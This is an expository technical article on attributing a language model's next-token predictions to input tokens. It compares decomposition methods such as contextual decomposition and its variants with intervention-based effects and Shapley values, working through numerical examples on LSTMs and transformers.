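# Attributing a language model's prediction to particular input tokens by decomposition and intervention

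## What it means to credit a prediction to a token

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token attribution is the attempt to measure how much of one of those probabilities comes from particular tokens in the text. People use it when they debug or audit a model, or when they want to know whether an answer drew on the document they supplied with the question. "How much comes from" has at least two meanings here, and the same word in the same sentence can account for nearly all of the probability under one meaning and none of it under the other.

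### From text to probabilities

Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens before the model runs. GPT-5's vocabulary holds about 200,000 tokens, according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post that treats a language model as a classifier with one class per token. The choice of vocabulary affects the model's predictions. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates how the probability a model gives to the same characters would differ if it had been trained without a given subword in its vocabulary. Attribution therefore assigns credit to units that somebody chose beforehand. Each input token also has a position in the sequence, and the same token at two positions counts as two separate candidates for credit.

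The model does not compute probabilities directly. For every token $j$ in the vocabulary it first computes a raw score, the logit $z_j$, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 2 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Knowing that an input token added 2 to one word's logit therefore tells us very little unless we also know how the token changed the logits of the other candidates. A word can also become more probable without any rise in its own logit if the other candidates' logits fall.

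Much of the early work on this subject used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that processes a text one token at a time and carries two vectors along, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, write its update at step $t$ as

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state; $g_t$ holds candidate new content. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the result shows up in $h_t$, from which the logits follow by a linear map. An early token has only one route to a late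 prediction. It has to pass through every state in between, and each later token multiplies whatever the early one left behind.

Today's large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position and sends all of them through a stack of layers. Writing $r_t^l$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $l$, each layer computes

$$r_t^l = r_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l$$

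Here $a_t^l$ is the output of attention, which mixes in information from the same and earlier positions in proportions that depend on the tokens. $m_t^l$ is the output of a feed-forward network (an MLP) that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. Information from an early token can reach the last position in a single attention step, through the positions in between, or both.

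### A share of the computation, or the result of a change

*LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Either Socrates is mortal or not". Linguists have used the pair "either" and "or" as a test case since Chomsky in 1956. After processing the first four words, a model should give "or" a reasonable probability, and anyone who knows English would attribute that to "either". It is hard to determine how much of the probability is due to "either", because the network applies three more rounds of nonlinear functions to that word's contribution, one for each word of "Socrates is mortal", before it scores "or".

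One answer is to open up the computation and divide the logit of "or" into parts, one of which belongs to "either". The input stays as it is. Such a part is a *contribution*. For a transformer, *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) gives a division of this kind, in which the logits at position $i$ are a sum of one term per input token plus a leftover bias term:

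$$\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \mathbf{z}'_{i,k} + \mathbf{b}_i$$

In the more recent *DePass* (2025), the token shares add up to the logit with no separate remainder. It's reassuring that both sums are correct, but this is weak evidence that the shares are the right ones, because infinitely many lists of numbers have the same total.

The other answer is to change the input and run the model again. One can delete "either", or replace it with "perhaps", and measure how much the probability of "or" changes. This change is an *effect*. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token in a similar way, by the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the whole prompt to its probability given the prompt without that token. This approach needs no splitting rule, but one has to decide what "without" means, and the choice of baseline can change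 the score a lot.

A component can contribute the whole output even though removing it would change nothing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy system with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally carries the input value $u$ and $f$ is a backup that contributes 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. If $u$ is 3, the ordinary run gives $y = 3 + 0$, so $x$ contributes the whole output. If $x is then set to 0, the backup contributes 3 and $y$ is still 3, so the effect of removing $x$ is 0. Both numbers are correct, because the contribution describes the ordinary run, while the effect compares that run with the one in which $x$ was set to 0.

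Little is known about how often this happens with real models and tokens. According to *RIFT* (2026), researchers have rarely checked the common attribution scores against causal effects in decoder-only models, the usual kind of text-generating transformer. The paper also reports that the few checks of attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, found moderate to weak agreement.

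### Total, direct and indirect effect

The standard way to make "change something" precise comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable $X$ to a chosen value $x$, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it, and lets the variables that depend on it update. In a language model, $X$ can be an input token or any internal state.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, compares a value $x$ with a reference value $x^*$. Let $Z$ be whatever lies between $X$ and the outcome $Y$, and let $Z_x$ be the value that $Z$ takes when $X = x$. Then:

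- The **total effect** is $E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$: switch $X$ and let the consequences run.
- The **natural direct effect** is $E(Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$: switch $X$, but hold the intermediate variables at the values they had under the reference.
- The **natural indirect effect** is $E(Y_{x^*,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$: leave $X$ at the reference and give the intermediate variables the values they would have had after the switch.

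There is also a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter picks the value of $Z$ instead of taking the natural one.

Pearl proves that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, and that in general the total equals the direct effect *minus* the indirect effect of the reverse switch. One of his examples shows why simple addition can fail. A patient takes aspirin only if he gets a certain treatment, and the treatment works only in the presence of aspirin. If he is treated, he recovers, so the total effect is 1. If he is treated but his aspirin is held at the untreated level, zero, he does not recover, so the direct effect is 0. If he is untreated but given the aspirin he would have taken with the treatment, he doesn't recover either (assuming aspirin alone does nothing), so the indirect effect is also 0. These effects sum to 0 because recovery needs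 both the treatment and the aspirin. Pearl's formula instead takes the indirect effect by starting from the treated patient and removing only the aspirin. The patient then fails to recover, so this effect is $-1$ and the total is $0 - (-1) = 1$.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people, since one would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. This problem doesn't arise with a language model because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the experimenter knows the whole causal graph, including every parameter, and can rerun the same input as often as necessary. Choosing which variables are worth setting is still hard, because the internal ones have no obvious meaning.

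Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables count as intermediate. Suppose we compare "either" with the reference "perhaps" and measure the effect on the logit of "or". In an LSTM, if the intermediate variables are the states over the words after "either", the direct effect is exactly zero, because "either" can affect the logit only through those states. In a transformer, if the intermediate variables are the states at "Socrates" and "is", the direct effect comes from what the position of "mortal", where the model computes its prediction, receives directly from the position of "either". McGrath and colleagues use a stricter definition that holds *everything* else fixed, so only components at the final position have a direct effect.

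The two senses of credit, contribution and effect, are connected in a strict form of decomposition. Multiplying a single layer's output by the unembedding matrix, with the final rescaling held at its original value, gives that layer's share of the logits. This share is also, up to sign, the layer's direct effect when an intervention replaces its output with zeros, but it need not resemble the total effect. McGrath and colleagues computed the share and the total effect for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, and the two correlated poorly at all but the late layers. When the researchers knocked out an attention layer, later layers changed their output and, in the middle of the network, restored roughly 70% of the lost logit. The experiment concerns layers and doesn't settle how often the same thing happens with tokens, but it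 shows that a large share doesn't necessarily imply a large total effect.

### Two tokens, worked through

The problem with Pearl's patient also arises in almost any sentence where two words jointly affect a prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target token has probability 0.05 when neither of two earlier tokens, A and B, is present, 0.20 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone and 0.90 with both. Together the two tokens raise the probability by 0.85. How much of that increase is due to A?

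Remove A from the full text and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10, a drop of 0.80. Remove B instead and it drops by 0.70. Starting from the text with neither token, adding A gains 0.15 and adding B gains 0.05. These are all genuine effects, and their sums are hopeless as shares of 0.85:

| Way of scoring | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one token from the full text | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
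| Add one token to the text with neither | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.85 |

The trouble is the *interaction*, the part of the output that depends on both tokens jointly:

$$0.90 - 0.20 - 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.65$$

Removal counts this 0.65 in both tokens' scores, so their sum is 0.65 too high. Addition leaves it out of both scores, so their sum is 0.65 too low.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate, takes an average. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. Add the $n$ tokens one at a time, note how much the output rises when token $i$ arrives, and average that rise over all $n!$ orders:

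$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\right]$$

where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. With two tokens there are two orders. A gains 0.15 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, which averages to 0.475; B gets $(0.05 + 0.70)/2 = 0.375$. In any single order the gains add up to 0.85, so the averages do as well.

Each token is credited with its effect alone plus half of the interaction, which gives $0.15 + 0.325$ for A and $0.05 + 0.325$ for B. The equal split is a convention. It treats the two tokens alike, but the model's behaviour doesn't determine how to divide an effect that appears only when both are present. Adding the tokens in a fixed order, A and then B, would credit A with 0.15 and B with 0.70, which also sum to 0.85. Real text also requires much more computation, because 20 tokens already have more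 than a million subsets. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs by Murdoch and colleagues, uses the same kind of average but applies it to the two to four terms inside each activation function, and the resulting word scores are not Shapley values.

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, also objects that Shapley values combine what a variable does uniquely, what several variables could each do on their own (redundancy), and what they can do only jointly (synergy). His method takes the redundant part to be the smaller of the two separate effects. For the numbers above, that gives 0.05 redundant, 0.10 unique to A, nothing unique to B and 0.70 synergistic, which again sum to 0.85. The interaction of 0.65 is the synergy minus the redundancy. An interaction near zero could therefore mean that two tokens work independently,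 or that substantial synergy and redundancy cancel. This split also depends on a convention, the rule for redundancy, and Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris define the interaction in the same way, except that they average over replacement inputs instead of leaving a token out, as the example does. They conclude that if you don't measure interactions, you are assuming they are zero. Sometimes that assumption is fine. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) switched off combinations of three groups of internal components and fitted a regression to the results. Adding every interaction term raised the explained variance only from 0.572 to 0.578. The sharing rule would hardly matter in that case, although the experiment tested components, not tokens, and both fits left more than two fifths of the variance unexplained.

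### Adding up in logits, adding up in probabilities

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the prediction. Most decompositions divide logits rather than probabilities because the final map to the logits is linear, so it can be applied to each part of a vector separately. The softmax that converts logits to probabilities is nonlinear and cannot be split this way.

Keep the same two tokens and hold the logits of all other candidates fixed. Raising the target from 0.05 to 0.20, as A does alone, then takes 1.56 on the logit; B's move from 0.05 to 0.10 takes 0.75. Now imagine a model in which the tokens do not interact in the logit at all, so that both together add exactly 2.31. The probability comes out at about 0.345. That is a rise of 0.295, whereas the separate rises of 0.15 and 0.05 make only 0.20. An interaction of nearly 0.10 has appeared in the probabilities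 of a model that has none in its logits. (In the original example, where both tokens bring the target to 0.90, the logit has to rise by 5.14, so there the interaction is real on either scale.)

Applying the softmax to each share of the logits does not give shares of the probability. The softmax of any one part already sums to 1 over the vocabulary, so the softmaxes of two parts cannot sum to the original distribution. Saphra and Lopez apply the softmax to the part of the logits that contextual decomposition assigns to the chosen words, and get a probability for "or" given "either" with the other words' part left out. This quantity is usable, but it is not a share of the model's actual probability.

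### What CD stands for

In the language-model literature, CD means contextual decomposition, the name Murdoch and colleagues gave their method in 2018. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes keep the name in *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019), as do Saphra and Lopez, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) keeps it for the transformer version. No established method for next-token prediction is called "causal decomposition". The closest use of the phrase is Jansma's, for his split of intervention effects, which he tests on a sentiment classifier.

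The confusion is understandable, because people have described CD in causal language for years. Jumelet and colleagues describe the part of each activation that CD assigns to the chosen words as the part those words "caused". But CD doesn't change the input or compare two runs of the model. Saphra and Lopez warn that changing the other words might alter the share CD gives to the chosen ones. Deciding whether CD deserves the word "causal" requires comparing its shares with what happens when the words are changed.

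## How contextual decomposition splits a recurrent network's prediction

To carry out CD, Murdoch and colleagues run the LSTM forward in the usual way and, at every time step, write the hidden state and the cell state as sums of two vectors:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

The $\beta$ vectors should hold what comes from the words in focus alone. The $\gamma$ vectors hold the rest, including interactions between the words in focus and other words. If "either" is the word in focus in "Either Socrates is mortal or not", we want $\beta$ after "mortal", because the network computes its score for "or" from the hidden state at that point.

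All four vectors start at zero, though Jumelet and colleagues got better results by starting from the state their model reaches after a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker. CD then needs a rule for computing the parts at each step from the parts at the previous one. Matrix multiplication is easy, since $W(\beta + \gamma) = W\beta + W\gamma$. The other two operations in an LSTM, the activation functions and the multiplication of one vector by another, mix the parts. CD handles each by a convention, and nearly all objections to the method are to these conventions.

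### Splitting a gate

With the previous hidden state in two parts, the input gate is

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i \beta_{t-1} + V_i \gamma_{t-1} + b_i)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token and $\sigma(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the matrices $W_i$ and $V_i$ and the bias $b_i$, a constant that is the same for every text. Murdoch and colleagues want to write the gate as a sum with one share for each term inside the brackets. They call this linearising.

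They average over all orders, as for a Shapley value, because the terms have no natural order. With two terms, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the share of $y_1$ is the mean of what it adds to the sigmoid when it comes first and when it comes second:

$$L_\sigma(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big([\sigma(y_1) - \sigma(0)] + [\sigma(y_1 + y_2) - \sigma(y_2)]\Big)$$

Let $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$. Adding $y_1$ first raises $\sigma$ by 0.381, and adding it second raises it by 0.462, so its share is the average, about 0.42. The same calculation gives $y_2$ a share of about $-0.19$. The two shares sum to 0.23, which is $\sigma(1) - \sigma(0)$.

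But the gate's value is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, not 0.23. The missing 0.5 is $\sigma(0)$, the gate's value when its input is zero, and it has to be assigned to some term if the parts are to sum to the gate's value. (The other activation function, tanh, doesn't have this problem because $\tanh(0) = 0$.) Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they considered only orders in which the bias comes first. The shares of the other terms then add up to the gate's value minus $\sigma(b)$, so the bias has to be assigned all of $\sigma(b)$, including the 0.5.

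An LSTM gate has up to four terms, which can be ordered in 24 ways, or 6 if the bias always comes first. Grouping the terms differently can also change the result. Murdoch and colleagues give the current word and the previous state separate shares, whereas Jumelet and colleagues first add the terms that belong to the same side. Suppose the 2 in the example consists of 1 from the current word and 1 from the previous state, both in focus. Averaging over all orders of the three separate terms gives the focus 0.435 instead of 0.421. The difference is small, but no fact about the network determines which number is right.

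*Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020), the April version of the paper on "either" and "or", gives the formula's last term as $\sigma(y_1)$ where the definition needs $\sigma(y_2)$, and the October version repeats the error. It is presumably a typo, since the text describes the correct average. The printed formula reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}[\sigma(y_1 + y_2) - \sigma(0)]$, which gives both terms the same share whatever their values. In the example, each would get 0.116, although one pushes the gate open and the other pushes it shut.

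### Multiplying the gates out

The input gate $i$ is now a sum of three groups of shares: $i^\beta$ from the words in focus, $i^\gamma$ from everything outside the focus, and $i^b$ from the bias. The forget gate $f$ and the candidate content $g$ are split the same way. The current word's share goes into the $\beta$ group if the word is in focus and into the $\gamma$ group otherwise.

The cell update is $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. Multiplying out $i_t \odot g_t$ gives nine products, and Murdoch and colleagues assign every one of them to a side:

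| | $g^\beta$ | $g^\gamma$ | $g^b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i^\beta$ | focus | remainder | focus |
| $i^\gamma$ | remainder | remainder | remainder |
| $i^b$ | focus | remainder | remainder |

A product belongs to the focus if both factors come from the words in focus, or if one does and the other is a bias. Any product with an outside factor goes to the remainder, as does the product of two biases. Multiplying out $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ gives six more products, and by the same rule two of them belong to the focus. The focus part of the new cell state is therefore

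$$\beta_t^c = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c + i^\beta \odot g^\beta + i^\beta \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

and the other ten products make up $\gamma_t^c$.

This example applies the forget step to a single number in the cell state, using invented values. "Either" is in focus and the network is reading "Socrates". The old cell value is 1.2, of which 1 belongs to "either" and 0.2 to the remainder. The focus part feeds 2 into the forget gate, everything else feeds in $-1$, and the bias is 0. From the numbers above, the gate is $0.731 = 0.5 + 0.421 - 0.190$, so the cell keeps $0.731 \times 1.2 = 0.877$. CD gives the focus $(0.5 + 0.421) \times 1 = 0.921$ and the remainder $-0.190 \times 1 + 0.731 \times 0.2 = -0.044$. The network multiplied everything in the cell by 0.731, but CD assigns "either" 0.921 of its original 1 because "Socrates" partly closed the gate and CD subtracts that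 loss from the remainder.

One operation is left, $h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. CD splits the tanh into two shares by the averaging rule and multiplies both by the whole output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)$$

Murdoch and colleagues didn't split $o_t$, because they found that doing so didn't improve their results. Both parts then go on to the next word, and the same steps repeat until the last state $h_T$. Multiplying the two parts of $h_T$ by the output matrix $W$ gives the two parts of the logits, $W\beta_T$ and $W\gamma_T$. The entry for "or" in $W\beta_T$ is the contribution of "either" to the logit of "or".

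Each new choice of focus requires another pass through the text. If we focus on each word in turn, the contributions generally won't add up to the logit, because a product between two different words counts as remainder in both passes. Murdoch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since they can subtract the contributions of a phrase's pieces from the contribution of the whole phrase to score how the pieces interact.

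### The sentiment experiments

CD was developed for LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. One LSTM was trained on Yelp reviews, and another on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), where people have labelled individual phrases as well as whole reviews.

On SST, CD's scores for single words had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a much simpler model that gives each word one fixed weight. The correlation was 0.72 for integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input) and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp, CD's correlation was 0.52, slightly below the 0.56 of an older decomposition method by Murdoch and Szlam.

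CD did best at finding phrases whose sentiment is the opposite of the surrounding sentence's. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, whereas the other methods rated "favorite" neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also looked for SST reviews in which a phrase covering one to two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. CD scored 0.74, plain gradients scored 0.61, and leave-one-out (replacing a word's vector with zeros) scored 0.58.

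These results show that CD's scores agree with people's judgments of the phrases, but not that the scores describe the LSTM. A network could treat "favorite" after "used to be" as a sign of a bad review, in which case the method that scored the word as negative would be the faithful one. The experiments also used classification into two classes, not prediction of the next word out of thousands.

### From partial logits to a probability

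For the softmax of the focus part of the logits, $v_\beta$, Saphra and Lopez write

$$P(Y \mid x_\beta) = \mathrm{softmax}(v_\beta)$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "or", "and" and the full stop, and gives them logits of 2, 1 and 1. The probability of "or" is then 0.58. If CD splits the logits into a focus part of 3, 0, 0 and a remainder of $-1$, 1, 1, the softmax of the focus part gives "or" 0.91 and the softmax of the remainder gives it 0.06. Multiplying these two distributions token by token and rescaling the results to sum to 1 recovers the model's own distribution, in which "or" has 0.58. The 0.91 therefore measures how strongly the focus part alone favours "or" over the other tokens.

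Although it is written like a conditional probability, it is what the output layer would compute from the hidden state $\beta_T$, which no input needs to produce. It is therefore neither the probability the model gives to "or" after a text that consists only of "either" nor an average over all the sentences that contain "either". Some values of $\beta_T$ are impossible for the network. Every number in an LSTM's hidden state lies between $-1$ and 1, but if the focus part of the cell is 4 and the remainder is $-2$, the averaging rule gives the focus a tanh share of 1.46. With the output gate nearly fully open, the focus part of the hidden state then exceeds 1, so the output layer cannot have encountered such a vector in training.

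Many language models also add a final bias to the logits, which makes some tokens more probable regardless of the text. This bias belongs to neither the focus nor the remainder, so the experimenter must decide whether to include it before applying the softmax. The choice affected the results when Jumelet and colleagues tested whether the subject's contribution alone favours the right verb form in short sentences with a singular subject. In their variant of CD, it did so in 73.3% of cases with the output bias and 91.3% without it.

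### Nearly linear gates

In the April version, Saphra and Lopez justify CD by saying that LSTMs behave almost linearly on natural text, so the method can split hidden states with little error. They report that the sum of the two parts of the logits differs from the true logits by less than $10^{-5}$ of their size.

If the gates were linear, the order of the terms wouldn't matter and the averaging would be harmless. The gates are nearly linear for small inputs. With $y_1 = 0.2$ and $y_2 = -0.1$, the two orders credit $y_1$ with 0.0498 and 0.0500, whereas with 2 and $-1$ they gave 0.381 and 0.462. But an LSTM needs large inputs to its forget gates to retain "either". A gate at 0.5 for three words in a row leaves only an eighth of the original content, so the gates must stay close to 1, which the sigmoid reaches only far outside its nearly linear middle range. Even with linear gates, the multiplications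 between them would remain.

The evidence cited for near-linearity is also weaker than the claim. It comes from *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018), which compared a recurrent network's hidden states over 20 time steps using a measure that is insensitive to linear transformations. The paper found that the states looked alike when the same input was repeated, but varied nonlinearly from step to step when every input was different, as they are in an ordinary sentence. The October version of Saphra and Lopez's paper drops the argument but keeps the error figure.

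That figure can't support the claim anyway. Whatever order the terms are added in, the rises sum to the total rise, so their averages do too. Multiplying out a product of sums doesn't change its value, and the rule for the cross terms only assigns each one to a part. The two parts therefore sum exactly to the true state at every step, for any weights, so an untrained network with random weights would also pass the test. The error of $10^{-5}$ presumably comes from floating-point rounding.

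The figure does not measure whether credit is divided correctly between the two parts. For example, the misprinted gate formula gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal shares of 0.116. Equal shares are plainly a bad account of 2 and $-1$, yet they sum to 0.23, exactly as the correct shares do. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that their measurement misses errors in how credit is divided between the words in focus and the interactions. They call this error crucial because their measure of how much words depend on each other is based on the interactions.

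Different versions of CD can divide credit differently even when the parts in each add up exactly to the same output. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended CD to image classifiers and changed the rules because the original ones worked poorly on deep networks. For the ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the new rule applies the function to the focus part alone and assigns the rest of the output to the remainder. If the focus part is 2 and the remainder is $-3$, the total is $-1$ and the ReLU returns 0. The new rule splits this 0 into 2 and $-2$, which gives the focus part twice as much credit as the averaging rule, which splits it into 1 and $-1$.

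### Where the biases go

The biases can't simply be subtracted at the end, because they sit inside the gates, which multiply everything that passes through them. CD therefore has to divide credit between the biases and the tokens at each step. In the forget example, the bias was zero, and the resulting gate value of 0.5 still carried half of the old content of "either" forward. CD counted that half as a contribution of "either". This seems reasonable, although one could equally say that the network retains content by default and that "either" did nothing to cause this.

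Jumelet and colleagues object to putting the bias first in every order. Suppose a sigmoid gate receives 2 from the bias, 2 from the words in focus and nothing else. If the bias goes first, it accounts for a rise of 0.381 and the words for only 0.101, because the sigmoid is flatter above 2. Averaging over both orders gives each of them 0.241. The two inputs are equal, so the nearly fourfold difference comes only from the order. Jumelet and colleagues therefore use all orders, and they add that they noticed how much this mattered only after reviewers had seen the paper.

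Their comparison of the two conventions shows how large the effect can be in a trained language model. They removed every product that involves a bias and checked whether the rest of the subject's contribution still favoured the right verb in short sentences with a singular subject. For the same model and sentences, it did in 7.7% of cases with the bias first and in 69.7% with all orders. Singular verbs depended on the biases much more than plural ones under both conventions, so comparing two kinds of sentence may be safer than relying on a single score. Anyone who quotes a CD score should still say which convention it uses for the biases.

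### Interactions as remainder

Murdoch and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the contribution made solely by the words in focus, so they assign every product with an outside factor to the remainder. Jumelet and colleagues argue that this discards information that belongs to the focus. In their example, a verb's form depends on the subject, but the words between the subject and the verb determine when the form is needed. Those words open the gate that lets the subject's number through. This interaction is a product of an inside and an outside factor, so CD puts it in the remainder. The same could happen with "or", which becomes likely only once "Socrates is mortal" has completed a clause. Jumelet and colleagues propose other ways of allocating the products, which lead to different results on grammatical tasks.

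There is a further difficulty, in that CD doesn't apply its own rule consistently. Inside an activation function, the averaging splits each interaction equally. Take the forget gate again, with inputs 2 and $-1$. The interaction there is

$$\sigma(1) - \sigma(2) - \sigma(-1) + \sigma(0) \approx 0.08$$

and half of it, 0.04, is part of the 0.42 that goes to the focus. When the gate then multiplies the cell state, the focus gets nothing from the products it shares with outside words. So CD splits interactions evenly in one operation and gives them all to the remainder in the next. The focus part is neither the contribution of the chosen words alone nor that contribution plus a fixed fraction of their interactions, and how far it is from either depends on the weights and the sentence.

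### Words outside the focus

The focus part changes when the other words change because, as Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, the outside term $y_2$ appears in the formula for the share of $y_1$. With $y_1 = 2$, the share is 0.42 if the other words contribute $-1$ and 0.21 if they contribute 3. The softmax of the focus part therefore doesn't let Saphra and Lopez study one word "while controlling for the influence of the rest of the sequence", contrary to what they say. A related problem is that the resulting functions are still nonlinear, so Jumelet and colleagues avoid the word "linearising". Outside words also affect the focus part through the output gate, which Murdoch and colleagues don't decompose and which multiplies the focus part directly.

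Jin and colleagues want scores that don't depend on context so they can measure what two phrases gain by combining. They define this gain as the importance of the combined phrase minus the importance of each phrase on its own. The importance of "not" on its own has no clear meaning if its score already depends on the "interesting" that comes after it.

Their repair, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), replaces the actual surroundings with an average over plausible ones. They train a language model on the classifier's training data and use it to generate alternative words around the phrase, 20 samples with 10 neighbouring words in the main experiments. They run the classifier on each sample, record the input to every activation function, and define the focus share as the average change when the focus part is present rather than absent:

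$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\big]$$

If the samples gave $-1$ half the time and 3 the other half, an input of 2 would get 0.25 in both sentences. SCD treats products the same way, so it credits the focus with its interactions with a typical context instead of assigning them all to the remainder. Words outside the sampled neighbourhood stay as they are, so in long texts the score is only partly independent of context.

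Jin and colleagues propose a second method, sampling and occlusion (SOC), that doesn't use the network's internals. It samples the words around a phrase as SCD does, replaces the phrase with padding tokens, and averages the change in the output. SOC is therefore an intervention, while SCD is still a decomposition, though it includes an intervention-like average.

The tests used LSTM classifiers for SST, Yelp and TACRED, a dataset for naming the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence. The figures below are correlations with a linear model's coefficients for words and with human labels for phrases.

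| Method | SST words | SST phrases | Yelp words | TACRED words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| CD with the rules of Singh and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

SCD beats CD in every column. The first two rows also show how much two versions of CD can differ, even though both add up to the model's output. The middle row is perhaps the result that counts most against CD, because feeding the phrase to the network alone did better in three of the four columns. But this shortcut relies on the network behaving sensibly on fragments. When Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM with reversed labels for isolated words, its accuracy on full sentences did not change, but the shortcut's correlation for SST words fell to $-0.38$.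 SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60.

The word columns somewhat favour Jin and colleagues' methods. A linear model gives each word the same coefficient in every sentence, so scores that don't depend on context match it more easily. When Jin and colleagues averaged the scores over the SST test set before comparing them, the gap between CD and SCD for words shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. The gap for phrases, which are compared with human judgements, stayed at 0.09, so the advantage doesn't come only from how they evaluated the word scores.

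The repair helps when comparing the influence of "either" across many sentences or measuring interactions by subtraction, because both require scores that don't shift for unrelated reasons. It may be unsuitable for explaining why the model predicted "or" in this particular sentence, because it averages over sentences the model never read, while "Socrates is mortal" is part of the explanation. Jin and colleagues accept this when they classify their approach as a global explanation, one that describes a model's average behaviour, applied to individual predictions.

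## Interactions between words, and predictions made by default

CD assigns every product between a chosen word and another word to the remainder. In generalised contextual decomposition (GCD), introduced by Jumelet and colleagues, the analyst instead decides which of the 15 products in an LSTM's cell update belong to the chosen words. The analyst can then answer several questions from one run of the network, including how much of a prediction doesn't come from any word.

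### Choosing which products count

Jumelet and colleagues call the network's bias terms *intercepts*, to avoid confusion with other kinds of bias. They use three main interaction sets:

- IN measures the contribution of a word or phrase. It keeps the products that CD keeps and adds content from the focus that passes through a gate that other words open. The reverse case, in which the focus opens a gate for outside content, stays in the remainder. IN also adds the product of two intercepts, but only while the network is reading a word in focus.
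- INTERCEPT measures what comes from the network's own constants. No word is in focus, and all tokens count as outside. The inside part starts as the network's initial state and grows through the products of two intercepts.
- ¬INTERCEPT goes back to a word or phrase in focus and drops every product that has an intercept as a factor.

In an example with invented values, the network reads a word in focus and multiplies the input gate $i$ by the candidate content $g$ for one number in the cell. The gate is 0.9, with 0.4 from the focus, 0.2 from words outside it and 0.3 from the intercept. The content is 0.3, with 0.5 from the focus, $-0.3$ from words outside it and 0.1 from the intercept.

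| Product | Value | CD | IN | ¬INTERCEPT | INTERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i^\beta g^\beta$ | 0.20 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| $i^\beta g^b$ | 0.04 | kept | kept | – | kept |
| $i^b g^\beta$ | 0.15 | kept | kept | – | kept |
| $i^\gamma g^\beta$ | 0.10 | – | kept | kept | kept |
| $i^b g^b$ | 0.03 | – | kept | – | kept |
| The other four | −0.25 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.30 | |

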